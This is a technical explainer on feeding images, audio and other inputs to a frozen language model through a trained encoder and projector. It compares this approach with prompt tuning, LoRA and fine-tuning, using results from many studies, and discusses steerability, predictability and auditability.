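# Conditioning a frozen language model through a trained encoder and projector, and what this means for control and predictability

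## What it means to feed a frozen language model through a trained encoder

A language model is a neural network that continues text by computing how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Its weights, often billions of numbers, determine that computation, and its developers set them by training the network on a very large body of text. Conditioning a frozen language model through an encoder gives the model images, speech or sensor data without changing those weights. The method adds two networks before the model. The encoder turns an image, recording or document into feature vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise its content. The projector converts the feature vectors into vectors of the size that the language model accepts. The language model, which produces the text, is called the frozen decoder because its weights stay fixed.

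The method dates from 2021 and still works on decoders a hundred times larger than the one it started with. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) joined a vision encoder of about 400 million weights to GLM-5.2, a text-only model with 743 billion, and trained only the 50-million-weight projector between them. The combined system correctly answered 56.8% of the questions on MMMU-Pro, a multiple-choice test about images. It still got 42.3% with the images removed, so a good part of that score comes from the language model guessing well from the question alone.

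### From words to the next word

*Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models* (Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues, 2021) introduced Frozen, the system that gave the method its present form. Frozen's language model has 7 billion weights and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A program first cuts the text into these tokens. The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, in a table that holds one such vector per vocabulary entry, some 131 million numbers in all.

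The sequence of vectors then passes through 32 layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier positions, never later ones, into each position, and a small network then transforms each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and rescales them into probabilities. Researchers call this run, from input vectors to probabilities, the forward pass. To write a sentence, the surrounding program picks a token (the most probable one, in the simplest scheme), appends it to the input and repeats the run.

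Only the lookup table deals with words. Everything after it is arithmetic on vectors of 4,096 numbers, which can be done just as well on vectors that aren't in the table. The encoder and projector use this to supply such vectors to the model.

Freezing a language model's weights fixes the function from input vectors to next-token probabilities. The same sequence of vectors will always give the same probabilities, apart from rounding differences between machines, but a program that samples from those probabilities can still produce different sentences. Freezing does not limit which vectors the model can be given.

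### One image, from pixels to answer

Suppose a user gives Frozen a photograph of an aeroplane and asks who invented it. The system pads the picture to a square and resizes it to 224 by 224 pixels, which makes about 150,000 numbers across the three colour channels. The encoder, a standard image network (NF-ResNet-50), condenses these into a single vector of 2,048 numbers. The projector is a linear map (one matrix multiplication) that expands the 2,048 numbers to 8,192 and splits the result into two projected vectors of 4,096, each the same size as a token embedding. The system places these vectors before the embeddings of the question, and the decoder processes everything as one sequence. Attention carries information from earlier positions to later ones, so the two vectors can affect how the decoder processes every word of the question and the answer.

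In one such sample the decoder supplied the knowledge that the Wright brothers invented the aeroplane. The captions that trained the encoder could not have taught it that, because the makers of the caption dataset had replaced proper names with general words such as "person". The encoder side supplied the aeroplane, and the decoder supplied the brothers from its training on text. (Tsimpoukelli and colleagues picked their samples by hand and needed about five attempts to get past repetitive or irrelevant output, so the sample illustrates the division of labour and says little about reliability.)

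Tsimpoukelli and colleagues tried one, two and four vectors per image and found two best for their design. Later systems usually pass one vector for each small patch of the image, which can mean well over a hundred. Other kinds of input can be passed in the same way. *Alignment Is All You Need* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) turns a second of audio into roughly six to twelve projected vectors. *Projector Is All You Train* (Iskandar, Selvan and Victoroff, 2026) passes a three-dimensional object made of 8,192 coloured points to the decoder as 513 vectors.

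### The training objective, and why errors pass through fixed weights

Frozen learned from about three million images with captions. Write x for an image, v₁ to vₙ for its projected vectors, and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of its caption. Training maximises

log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | v₁, …, vₙ, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over the tokens in the caption. At each position the decoder receives the projected vectors and the correct earlier tokens, and the objective increases with the probability it gives to the correct next token. If a caption has three tokens and the decoder gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, the natural logarithms sum to about −2.4. The maximum is zero. Most later papers describe this as minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is the same quantity with its sign reversed and usually averaged.

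The formula contains the decoder's weights, θ, and the encoder side's weights, φ, but the maximisation runs only over φ. The decoder's predictions still determine each caption's score, but because θ stays fixed, the optimiser can improve those predictions only by changing the vectors that the encoder side puts in.

To do that it needs to know in which direction to change them, and the backward pass computes this. Starting from the loss L (the negative of the sum above), it works back through the layers and finds, for each intermediate number, how much the loss would change if that number moved a little. At the decoder's input this yields a gradient for every projected vector: the direction, among 4,096 dimensions, that would make the correct caption more or less probable. The chain rule of calculus carries the computation on into the encoder side:

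∂L/∂φ = Σₖ (∂L/∂vₖ) · (∂vₖ/∂φ)

The decoder's weights appear in the first factor as constants. Computing a derivative through a weight and updating that weight are separate operations. Ordinary training does both, but training with a frozen decoder computes derivatives through the decoder's weights without updating them.

Training an encoder and projector this way requires the decoder's weights, or at least a service that returns gradients at the decoder's input. An interface that returns only text is not enough. Each training step must also run forwards and backwards through the whole decoder, however small the projector is. Even so, Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained their encoder from random weights and stopped after about twelve hours and roughly one pass over the data.

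The objective also doesn't require a projected vector to resemble the embedding of any word. A vector far from every entry in the embedding table is a good solution if it raises the probability of the right caption.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers were steering frozen language models with vectors before anyone attached an image encoder to one. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) asked whether every sentence has a vector that makes an unmodified language model output it. They used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer, and searched for a separate vector for each sentence, adding it to the network's internal state at every step. For their largest model, a vector of 4,096 numbers recovered at least 99% of the tokens in the test sentences. But the search was delicate, and they knew of no encoder that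 could supply such vectors. They doubted that a simple one would work without further adjustment.

The next step was to learn vectors for a whole task. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) trained a short sequence of vectors for a task such as turning data tables into sentences, and fed them into every layer of a frozen GPT-2. *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) simplified this by adding trained vectors only at the input, where they are called a soft prompt. For an 11-billion-weight model, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 trained numbers per task. In both methods, the trained vectors replace an instruction like "summarise this" and are the same for every example, while the data is still supplied as text.

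In Frozen, the soft prompt depends on the image instead of being constant. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues called their method a kind of "image-conditional prefix tuning", but it is closer to prompt tuning because the vectors enter only at the input. As a control, they trained the same system with every image blacked out. Once trained, that encoder always produces the same two vectors, which amount to a constant soft prompt. The full system answered questions about pictures better than this blind baseline did, and only that difference is evidence that the image mattered.

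### Three designs that share the word "frozen"

Frozen trained its encoder and projector together and left the decoder unchanged. A second design trains only the projector, which connects an encoder and a decoder that others have already trained. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) reduced the projector to a single linear map into a 6-billion-weight model, and found that training the encoder as well helped relatively little. The systems of Lee, Zhou and Iskandar and their colleagues also train only the projector. In both designs, the decoder's layers perform the same computation as before, and as Iskandar and colleagues point out, its existing language skills cannot drift because nothing updates its weights. A system can still make small additions to the decoder's input, such as the two input-only tokens that Iskandar and colleagues use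 to mark where the object's vectors begin and end.

The confusion comes from a design that inserts new trained layers into the decoder. *Flamingo* (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) kept every original layer of a language model fixed and placed new layers between them, through which the text positions draw directly on the image features. A gate multiplies each new layer's output by tanh(α), where α starts at zero, so before training the new layers contribute nothing and the model's output matches the original exactly. Training moves α away from zero. The fixed layers then receive inputs that the original model would never have passed to them, so the model computes a different function even though its original weights are unchanged.

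The additions can be very large. In the vision version of Meta's Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), new layers follow every fourth attention layer, and for the 405-billion-weight model they hold about 100 billion weights. *Llama Herd Expands*, a news report on the later Llama 3.2, notes that the vision models respond to text exactly as Llama 3.1 does, which makes them drop-in replacements. This assurance is useful but can mislead, because it covers only the computation that runs when no image is present. When an image is present, the new layers also run, so test results from the original model no longer apply to the running network.

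Other systems have a projector but do not keep the decoder frozen throughout training. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (Gröger, Ouerghemi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual recipe for multimodal models as training the projector while the encoder and decoder stay fixed, then training the full model jointly. The decoder that users receive therefore has different weights from the original. A product description that mentions a projector doesn't establish whether the decoder changed, but comparing the decoder's final weights with the original release does.

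### Steerability, predictability and auditability

Even when the decoder provably computes the same function, its behaviour on projected vectors has to be measured. Lee and colleagues found that the average image vector and the average text vector at GLM-5.2's input were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0.02. They had trained their projector on single images only. When they asked questions that needed several images, 44.5% of the responses contained no answer that the scoring program could extract. With the same decoder weights and the same questions but no images, the figure was 1.7%.

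People who ask whether such a system is "under control" may mean any of three things.

*Steerability* is the degree to which someone can bring about a chosen behaviour through the input alone. Researchers can test it by naming a behaviour in advance, training the encoder side or writing an instruction to produce it, and counting how often the behaviour appears on inputs not used in training.

*Predictability* is how well someone can predict what the system will do with a new input. To measure it, a tester predicts the outputs for a fresh set of inputs, using what is known about how the decoder answers equivalent text, and then counts how many predictions are correct.

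*Auditability* is how well an outsider can determine what information the projected vectors carried and whether the answer depended on it. Testing it means giving an examiner the weights and the recorded vectors, but not the original image, and asking what the decoder received. The examiner's account is then checked by changing the vectors and observing the effect on the answer.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. Lee and colleagues warn that behaviour trained into the projector acts on the decoder like an instruction in the prompt, and that a stronger prompt can override it. A decoder that is easy for its builder to steer is therefore also easy for a user to redirect, which makes its behaviour harder to forecast for anyone who does not control all the inputs. Auditing is also harder than with an ordinary chatbot, whose prompt an examiner can read. Projected vectors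 cannot be read in the same way because they do not necessarily correspond one to one with entries in the decoder's vocabulary, as Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) found in *LATENTLENS*. The examiner can, however, store the vectors and run them through the same fixed weights repeatedly, changing one at a time.

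## Choosing between a trained encoder, prompt tuning, adapters and fine-tuning

Prompt tuning, adapters, LoRA and full fine-tuning are common tools for text tasks, where the language model can already process the input and only its response needs to change. For a new text task, the builder chooses between training a soft prompt and changing the model's weights. A new kind of input, such as images or recordings, usually requires an encoder and a projector, and the builder chooses whether to train the language model too. Much of the same evidence applies to both choices, since both depend on what happens when the original weights change.

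### Where each method makes its change

Prompt tuning changes only the input, while prefix tuning changes the attention in every layer. In attention, each position produces a key, which determines how strongly other positions attend to it, and a value, which is the information they take from it. Prefix tuning adds trained keys and values, as if extra positions came before the text.

An adapter is a small network inside a layer. A typical one compresses the layer's vector from 4,096 numbers to a few dozen, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to 4,096 and adds it to the original vector. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B is 4,096 × r, A is r × 4,096, and the rank r is small, such as 8. Only A and B are trained. Their product has the same shape as W, so an engineer can add it to W after training and run the model at its original speed.

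| Method | Where the change enters | Do the trained values vary with the input? | Access needed for training | How to remove it | What it leaves unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder and projector, frozen decoder | Input sequence | Yes: new vectors for each input | Gradients at the decoder's input | Leave the vectors out | All decoder weights and the text-only path |
| Prompt tuning | Input sequence | No | Gradients at the decoder's input | Leave the vectors out | All model weights, and every run without the prompt |
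| Prefix tuning | Attention in every layer | No | Gradients at every layer, and a way to insert keys and values there | Leave the prefix out | All model weights, and every run without the prefix |
| Adapter | Between or inside layers | No | Gradients, and the ability to alter the layers | Bypass the modules | The original weights, but not the computation while the adapter runs |
| LoRA | Selected weight matrices | No | Those matrices and their gradients | Unload it, or restore the original weights after a merge | The original weights if stored separately, but not the computation while LoRA is loaded |
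| Full fine-tuning | All weights | No | All weights, with memory for their gradients | Reload the original model | The architecture |

Some systems fall between a constant soft prompt and an encoder. *PromptEmbedder* (Tsai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a small language model that takes a description of the task and produces five vectors for a larger, frozen one. The larger model is an embedder, which turns a text into a single vector so that a search engine can compare it with others. The five vectors change with the task description but not with the text to be embedded. The method reached 96.0% to 99.8% of LoRA's performance. To move to a new frozen model, Tsai and colleagues left the small model unchanged and trained only a new linear map, whereas LoRA's matrices fit only the model they were trained on.

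### What freezing guarantees, and on what conditions

When the input is text alone, the model uses only the decoder's weights and the word embeddings. Training the encoder and projector therefore does not change the function the model computes for such input, as long as the numerical precision, serving software and decoding settings stay the same.

Those conditions matter because engineers change them in deployment for reasons unrelated to training. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, to make room for the encoder on the same machine, changes the function the model computes. Different serving software may add numbers in a different order, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, after which the rest of the answer may diverge. A new sampling temperature changes what users see even if the model's own probabilities stay the same.

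The input also has to be strictly text only. A soft prompt that stays in place for every request ends the guarantee. An enlarged vocabulary can also end it, even if every original weight survives, because the new output rows can score higher than the old ones. *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports an example from adapting speech recognisers to 50 languages with little recorded speech. Two of the recognisers lacked some of the characters, so Zolkepli kept all their pretrained weights and added a row for each missing character. The new rows started with zero weights and a low bias, which should have kept the new characters out of the output. But before any training, one recogniser repeated its first new character on 1,149 of 1,250 test clips.

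When the conditions hold, measurements match the guarantee exactly. *Omni-Embed-Mini* (Kurpath, Kaithakkodan and colleagues, 2026) extended a frozen text embedder to speech, other audio, images, video and scanned documents. The 0.9-billion-weight system scored 49.57 on a set of eight text-search tasks, and separately trained versions had the same score on every task to four decimal places.

Like freezing, LoRA can guarantee that text requests run on the original model, provided the operator stores its matrices separately and loads them only when an image arrives. When an image is present, a frozen decoder applies its original function to new vectors, while LoRA changes the function itself. An auditor who has studied the original layers can therefore apply that knowledge directly to the frozen decoder, but has to check how much of it still holds for the LoRA-trained one.

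The guarantee also doesn't cover abilities with images that a system already has. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, on five skills in turn, including counting objects and reading clocks. When they trained only the vision encoder and left the language model fixed, the average score on eight other image benchmarks fell by 10.8 points, from 76.4. Training only the projector lowered that average by 1.3 points, but it raised scores on the new skills by just 2.3 points, compared with 31.8 when the language model itself was trained.

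### Parameter counts, and why they mislead

Papers often present a small number of trained parameters as evidence that a method is gentle. Take a decoder with 7 billion weights, embeddings of 4,096 numbers and 32 layers:

| What trains | Calculation | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Soft prompt of 20 vectors | 20 × 4,096 | 81,920 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on two square matrices per layer | 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) × 2 × 32 | 4,194,304 |
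| Prefix of 20 positions, keys and values | 20 × 4,096 × 2 × 32 | 5,242,880 |
| Projector from 5,120 through 2,048 to 4,096 | 5,120 × 2,048 + 2,048 × 4,096 | 18,874,368 |

Excluding its 6,144 bias terms, the projector has 4.5 times as many trained numbers as LoRA, and training the encoder as well could add hundreds of millions more. But only LoRA changes how the model processes text-only requests. It corrects 64 matrices of about 16.8 million weights each. Once an engineer merges the corrections, LoRA's 4.2 million trained numbers have altered up to 1.07 billion weights, which the model uses for every text request.

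Freezing is therefore conservative because the trained weights sit outside the path that text takes, not because there are few of them. For example, among the embedders that Kurpath and colleagues compared, training Omni-Embed-Mini changed 7.3% of its weights but left its text model untouched. Five of its six open competitors had at most 2.5% of their weights trained, but none had its backbone, the pretrained model at its core, entirely frozen.

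The choice of which decoder weights to train also affects how much performance the model loses on other tasks. Most layers of a modern language model contain a feed-forward network with three matrices of equal size. Two detect features, and the third writes the result back into the stream of vectors. When Zhu and colleagues trained all three, performance on the other image benchmarks fell by 15.7 points. Training only the two that detect features, which hold two thirds of those weights, reduced it by 2.1 points, and the model learned the new skills almost as well.

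### Evidence for leaving the decoder alone

The original comparison comes from Frozen. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues trained one version with the language model fixed and another in which they fine-tuned it along with the vision encoder. They trained both only on captions, then tested them on questions about pictures. With no worked examples in the prompt, the frozen version answered 29.5% correctly and the fine-tuned version 24.0%. The fine-tuned version did worse even than the blind baseline, a frozen model that received no pictures and answered 26.2% correctly.

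The gap between the frozen and fine-tuned versions widened when the prompt included worked examples. With four examples, the frozen version scored 38.2%, the blind baseline 33.3% and the fine-tuned version 29.2%. On questions that also needed outside knowledge, the frozen version scored 12.6% with four examples and the fine-tuned version 4.6%. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attribute the damage from fine-tuning to the small amount of data, since three million captions is very little compared with the text used to train the language model.

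Much of what looks like knowledge lost in fine-tuning may be a habit of answering in the format of the latest training data. After Zhu and colleagues trained a model's feed-forward networks on counting, it began to describe ordinary pictures with sentences like "There are 2 photos in the photo". The more probability the model gave to number words in captions, the more its other scores had dropped (a rank correlation of 0.84). Those scores partly recovered when they trained the model on a different skill. A model fine-tuned only on captions could plausibly do badly on questions for the same reason, though nobody ran this test on Frozen.

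Frozen's results don't show that a frozen decoder is best when training data for the task exists. Adding question-and-answer data to training, with the language model still fixed, raised its benchmark score from 29.5% to 48.4%, but a specialist system trained on the same benchmark scored 73.8%. The paper also tested a fully fine-tuned version but not a LoRA version.

Omni-Embed-Mini compares results with and without LoRA on the text backbone, at two model sizes. In the 0.9-billion-weight version, adding LoRA raised scores for every kind of input except text by 1.1 to 5.7 points and lowered the text score by 3.1. In the 2.3-billion-weight version, it lowered every score, with speech falling from 41.6 to 31.0 and text by less than a point. Kurpath and colleagues suggest that at the larger size, the updates disturbed an alignment between speech and text that the projectors had already learned.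 The larger version also started from a backbone that could already process images, so the two versions differ in more than size.

*SLQ* (Lou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) froze models that already handled images and turned them into image search engines. It appended twenty trained vectors, the same for every input, to the end of the input and read the embedding from those positions. With an 8-billion-weight model, the right picture for a caption was among the top five results 79.7% of the time, compared with 79.4% for LoRA and 78.2% for full fine-tuning. The scores were close, but training took 39 GPU hours with the trained vectors, 130 with LoRA and 404 with full fine-tuning.

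The second study used far less data. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) compared soft prompts with LoRA on finding objects in 20 specialised kinds of image, such as aerial photographs and factory inspections, with ten images to learn from in each. On a 0 to 100 score for the accuracy of the boxes drawn around objects, the unmodified 8-billion-weight model got 10.8. Soft prompts averaging 7,168 trained numbers reached 14.2. The best LoRA setting also reached 14.2, with 174.6 million. That LoRA then lost 35% of the model's accuracy on general questions about images, and the highest-rank one lost 56%, while the soft prompt lost nothing. (A LoRA of rank 4 had no measurable effect on a separate test of locating described objects, so the size of the update does matter within a single method.)

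The soft prompt showed zero loss on the general questions because the experimenters removed it before asking them, so they were testing the original model. They kept LoRA loaded, but it would also have shown no loss if they had unloaded it. SLQ's scores for retained ability should probably be discounted for the same reason, since its twenty vectors serve no purpose in ordinary question answering. Both studies do show that LoRA damages other abilities while it is active. This is a real drawback for an operator who wants one model to handle everything at once, but it matters little if the operator can switch LoRA on and off for each request.

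Both studies also found that the position of trained vectors affects performance. In SLQ, ordinary prompt tuning did worse than LoRA, and trained vectors at the end of the sequence did better. In the object-finding study, a prompt between the image and the text averaged 12.4 on nine of the datasets, against 9.6 for one at the very front and 8.9 for no prompt. A poor result from prompt tuning may therefore be due to placement. Length also matters. On one dataset, a prompt of eight vectors lowered the score from 27.6 to 5.9, so a bad prompt can make a frozen model much worse at its task than no prompt.

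Fine-tuning also causes forgetting in quite different models. Pandey (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, trained a small text classifier on four tasks one after another. Accuracy on the earlier tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. LoRA also learned less, with a final average accuracy of 59.5% against 64.5% for full fine-tuning. Zolkepli found that fine-tuning on the 50 new languages made all 20 comparable speech recognisers worse at English, Spanish, French and German, typically by 5.7 points of character error rate (word error rate counted in characters). LoRA reduced the damage in two of three models but increased it slightly in the third, so it doesn't reliably protect what a model can already do.

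### Evidence for training the decoder too

The strongest result against freezing comes from *What matters when building vision-language models?* (Laurençon, Tronchon and colleagues, 2024). While designing Idefics2, an image-and-text model with 8 billion weights, they compared training recipes by average score on four image benchmarks after 6,000 training steps. The system scored 60.3 when they froze the vision encoder and language model and trained only the connecting modules, and 69.5 when they applied LoRA to the encoder and language model. They report a 12.9-point gain, but the scores in their table differ by 9.2. Full training of all the weights was unstable, and lowering the learning rate did not fix it.

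Laurençon and colleagues froze or adapted the vision encoder and the language model together, so the large nine-point difference can't be attributed to the language model alone. They also reported no text-only scores for either recipe, so the comparison leaves out any harm LoRA did to the language model's performance on ordinary text.

The same experiment included a design like Flamingo's, with new trained layers between the frozen ones. With the original weights frozen, it scored 66.7, compared with 60.3 for vectors placed only in the input. Adding LoRA raised its score by only 0.6. Inserted layers would suit a builder who has to keep the original weights but can accept a changed computation on images. However, this design had 1.3 billion more trainable weights than the input-only one and needed 10% more computation to run.

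Zolkepli froze each half of a speech recogniser in turn, using Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, which combines an audio encoder with a language model as the decoder. Before this training, the model got 60.9% of characters wrong, averaged over the 50 languages. After training on at most 1,000 clips per language, the error rate was 18.2% with everything trained, 19.6% with the decoder frozen and 21.0% with the encoder frozen. Freezing the decoder therefore lost 1.4 points of the 42.7-point improvement from training everything.

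The drop in performance was greater in a much larger model. Zolkepli trained different parts of Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe, which has 32 billion weights. Training only the audio side gave results 3.1 points worse than training everything, while freezing only the audio encoder made them 0.8 points worse. Training most of the language model's weights made little difference, though. Freezing its "routed experts", sub-networks that hold 29.4 billion weights and of which the model uses only a few for each token, made results 0.1 points worse at a constant learning rate and 0.8 points worse under the best training schedule. Freezing the projector made no difference beyond the usual variation between runs.

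The result shows that a decoder already trained to transcribe speech can stay fixed while the encoder learns most of what a new language requires. It is weak evidence about connecting a speech encoder to a decoder that has only processed text, because these decoders had learned to transcribe speech and the projectors already worked before the experiment began.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the conflict comes from what each experiment measured. The Idefics2 comparison measured performance only on the new inputs, where LoRA did clearly better. Omni-Embed-Mini tested its smaller version on both the new inputs and text, and LoRA improved performance on the new inputs but made it worse on text. These results are compatible because training the decoder often helps with the inputs it trains on, and a study that never tests the old abilities cannot detect whether they got worse.

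The task matters as well. Frozen had to answer English questions, which its language model could already handle, so the encoder only needed to identify what was in the picture. Zolkepli's decoders had to spell languages they had seldom or never transcribed, and it makes sense that some of the necessary learning had to happen in the decoder. At the far end are tasks for which the knowledge seems to be missing altogether. On medical images, both the soft prompts and LoRA in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* stayed below 1 out of 100, while a specialist detector trained on the same ten images per dataset reached 35.3. Ten images were evidently too few for either method to supply what the model lacked. (Theorems on what a prompt can make a fixed model express, which come later, address the limits of input alone.)

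Data size works in the same direction. With ten images per task, a soft prompt matched the best LoRA. With three million captions, full fine-tuning damaged a 7-billion-weight model's ability to do anything except write captions. The Idefics2 project could draw on far more varied material, including a collection of web documents with 350 million images placed among their original text. Such documents also give the decoder ordinary prose to train on while it learns about images, which plausibly limits the drift. No study here varied the amount of data while comparing frozen and trained decoders, so the effect of data size is inferred from separate experiments.

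Model size is a limited guide to whether a language model should stay frozen. LoRA did more harm in the larger Omni-Embed-Mini than in the smaller one. In SLQ, the advantage of frozen models over LoRA on searches that required reasoning grew from 3.3 points at 1 billion weights to 9.8 at 8 billion. But freezing the language model hurt performance more in the 32-billion-weight speech recogniser than in the 0.6-billion one, so a rule such as "large models should stay frozen" is a generalisation from one kind of task.

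It makes sense to train the encoder side first with the decoder frozen, then add LoRA and measure how much the score on the new input improves. If the gain is only a point or two, the frozen version is probably worth keeping, since its text behaviour needs no new testing beyond a check of the serving conditions. If the gain is nine points, freezing gives up a lot of performance, and the builder can keep the LoRA weights separate and load them only for the new inputs, so that text requests still run on the original model. Both versions need a blind baseline, because a decoder trained on the task may just have become better at guessing from the question.

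### How common strictly frozen decoders are

Some current systems keep the decoder strictly frozen, but this does not appear to be the norm. BLIP-2, an influential system from 2023, connected a frozen image encoder to a frozen language model. LLaVA, from the same year, froze the language model only in the first stage of training. The usual recipe that Gröger and colleagues describe in 2026 also freezes it only at the start.

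Kurpath and colleagues compared eight open embedders that cover text, images and audio, and only their own two left the backbone entirely frozen. One of the other six had updated 70% of its weights. Embedders are a specialised product, so this comparison doesn't show what the makers of large commercial assistants do.

The 2026 generative systems that keep the decoder fixed throughout, such as the one Lee and colleagues built on GLM-5.2, are research systems that add an input to a finished text model. Freezing is practical for a model as large as GLM-5.2 because updating the decoder would require memory for the gradients and optimiser state of every weight trained. Updating it would also mean that its developers' text evaluations no longer described the model that users receive.

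## Building and training the encoder and projector

Because the decoder is frozen, only the encoder and projector can learn to handle the new kind of input. Their design matters, but the text used as the training target can matter far more. Depending on the target, the same speech architecture can either follow a wide range of instructions about a recording or only transcribe it.

### Which encoder, and whether to train it

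Most builders start with an encoder that someone else has already trained. Ye, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?*, connected three speech encoders in turn to Qwen3-4B, a frozen decoder with 4 billion weights, and tested the systems on spoken questions. Whisper-large-v3 scored 30.7, WavLM-Large 27.3 and HuBERT-Large 25.7. Whisper had learned from recordings paired with transcripts and the other two from audio alone, which probably left Whisper's features closer to the meaning of text. (The systems also had to answer in speech, so the scores partly reflect how well they could speak.)

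*Mellow* (Deshmukh, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) found a similar result for general sounds when it compared two audio encoders. The smaller encoder, which had the better record at recognising sounds, raised the score on MMAU, a multiple-choice test about audio, from 43.3 to 46.3. The comparison used a fine-tuned decoder, but the result should also hold for a frozen one, because no projector can restore a distinction that the encoder's features have lost.

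Training the encoder as well as the projector can improve or worsen results. In *BLSP-KD*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained a projector between Whisper's encoder and a frozen 7-billion-weight decoder, then trained the encoder too. On recordings like those in the training data, translation improved from 22.0 to 22.5 BLEU (a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with reference translations). On recordings from a different source, it fell from 20.3 to 20.0, possibly because the encoder had overfitted. Zolkepli's 0.6-billion-weight speech recogniser, however, did worse on new languages with its encoder frozen than with its decoder frozen. It makes sense to train the encoder only for material that differs from its original training data, and to check the result on a test set from a different source.

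### How many projected vectors

Each projected vector takes up a position in the decoder's input and adds computation to every attention step. For speech, the number of vectors can be compared with the number of text tokens needed for the same content. Ye and colleagues counted an average of 3.32 text tokens per second in a large set of audiobook recordings. Whisper's encoder produces 50 feature vectors per second, about fifteen times as many.

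They then varied the rate from 50 projected vectors per second down to 2.08, keeping the total information at 600 bits per second so that only the spacing changed. Question answering peaked at 4.17 and 6.25 vectors per second. Transcription, which tests only listening, worked best between 4.17 and 12.5. The lowest rates hurt question answering largely because the decoder also had to generate speech at the same rate, so a system that only listens has more freedom to use low rates.

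A separate test suggests why a rate slightly above that of text works well. Ye and colleagues lengthened or shortened the token-embedding sequences of written exam questions by interpolating between neighbours, then fed them to the same frozen decoder. Accuracy stayed above 50% for lengths between 0.8 and 2.2 times the original and dropped sharply below 0.8. People speak at different speeds, so a system set exactly to the average text rate would produce too few vectors for many recordings.

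This limit applies to crude interpolation, but trained vectors can be much denser. *ARC-Encoder* (Pilchen, Grave and Perez, 2025) trained an encoder that compresses documents so that one projected vector replaces four or eight text tokens. At four tokens per vector, frozen decoders answered questions nearly as well as from the full text, which took 1.8 times as much computation to process.

Some builders go further and try to produce exactly one vector per text token, though an approximate match seems to be enough. In BLSP-KD, a small network gives each slice of audio a weight between 0 and 1, and the projector adds up slices until the weights reach 1, then outputs a vector. Compared with a fixed reduction in length, this improved translation from 21.5 to 22.0 BLEU on the familiar recordings but did slightly worse on general questions. Kang and Roy (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models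 with Audio for General-Purpose Speech Summarization*, found that averaging audio features word by word worked slightly worse than averaging them at regular intervals.

### Linear maps, small networks and attention

The simplest projector is a linear map, which turns each feature vector f into a projected vector v = Wf + b. A small multilayer network places a nonlinear function σ between two such maps:

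v = W₂ σ(W₁f + b₁) + b₂

The projector can be a single matrix or a small nonlinear network, which can respond to combinations of features that a single matrix can't pick out. Both designs treat each feature vector separately, so shortening a long sequence requires another step. A common choice is a stack of convolution layers, each of which merges a few neighbouring vectors and halves the sequence length. Three such layers reduce Whisper's 50 vectors per second of audio to about six.

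An attention-based projector combines the shortening with the mapping. It holds L trained vectors, called queries, and compares each query qₖ with every feature vector fₜ. Leaving out a scaling factor, a single layer computes

vₖ = Σₜ aₖₜ V fₜ, where aₖₜ is proportional to exp(qₖ · K fₜ)

K and V are trained matrices, and the weights aₖₜ for each query sum to one. Each projected vector can draw on any part of the image or recording. The drawback is that L stays the same however long the input is. *Language-Aware Distillation for Multilingual Instruction-Following Speech LLMs with ASR-Only Supervision* (Gopal, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested three values of L for speech. Increasing the number of queries from 64 to 128 cut the mismatch between the projected vectors and the transcript's token embeddings from 8.63 to 1.16, but increasing it to 256 only reduced the mismatch to 0.97.

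A single set of queries also worked poorly when shared across six languages. When Gopal and colleagues gave each language its own queries, with a small network to identify the language, the score for Chinese instructions rose from 2.87 to 3.33 out of 5. They kept the decoder and the speech encoder frozen throughout.

Whether a larger projector is worth having depends heavily on whether the decoder trains. Deshmukh and colleagues tried three projectors with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, once frozen and once fine-tuned. These are the scores on MMAU, where random guessing gets 26.0:

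| Projector | GPT-2 frozen | GPT-2 fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Linear map | 26.05 | 40.01 |
| Small nonlinear network | 25.89 | 41.29 |
| Transformer (attention-based) | 30.19 | 41.36 |

With the decoder frozen, the two simple projectors scored no better than guessing, and switching to the transformer gained about four points. With the decoder fine-tuned, the same switch gained 1.4 points. On a standard measure of caption quality, it raised the score from 4.53 to 10.26 with the frozen decoder, but only from 9.87 to 10.77 with the fine-tuned one. A fine-tuned decoder can adapt to awkward input vectors, but a frozen one can't, so the projector has to produce vectors that suit it.

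Fine-tuning beat every frozen version by a wide margin, and Deshmukh and colleagues chose it for their final system. But GPT-2 is a weak test of freezing. It is tiny by current standards and wasn't trained to follow instructions, so a frozen GPT-2 would do badly on multiple-choice questions even if they were given as text. Merullo and colleagues used a much larger frozen decoder and found a linear map sufficient. A builder with a capable decoder could reasonably start with a small network and switch to attention only if that improves the score on the new input.

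### Projected vectors made from word embeddings

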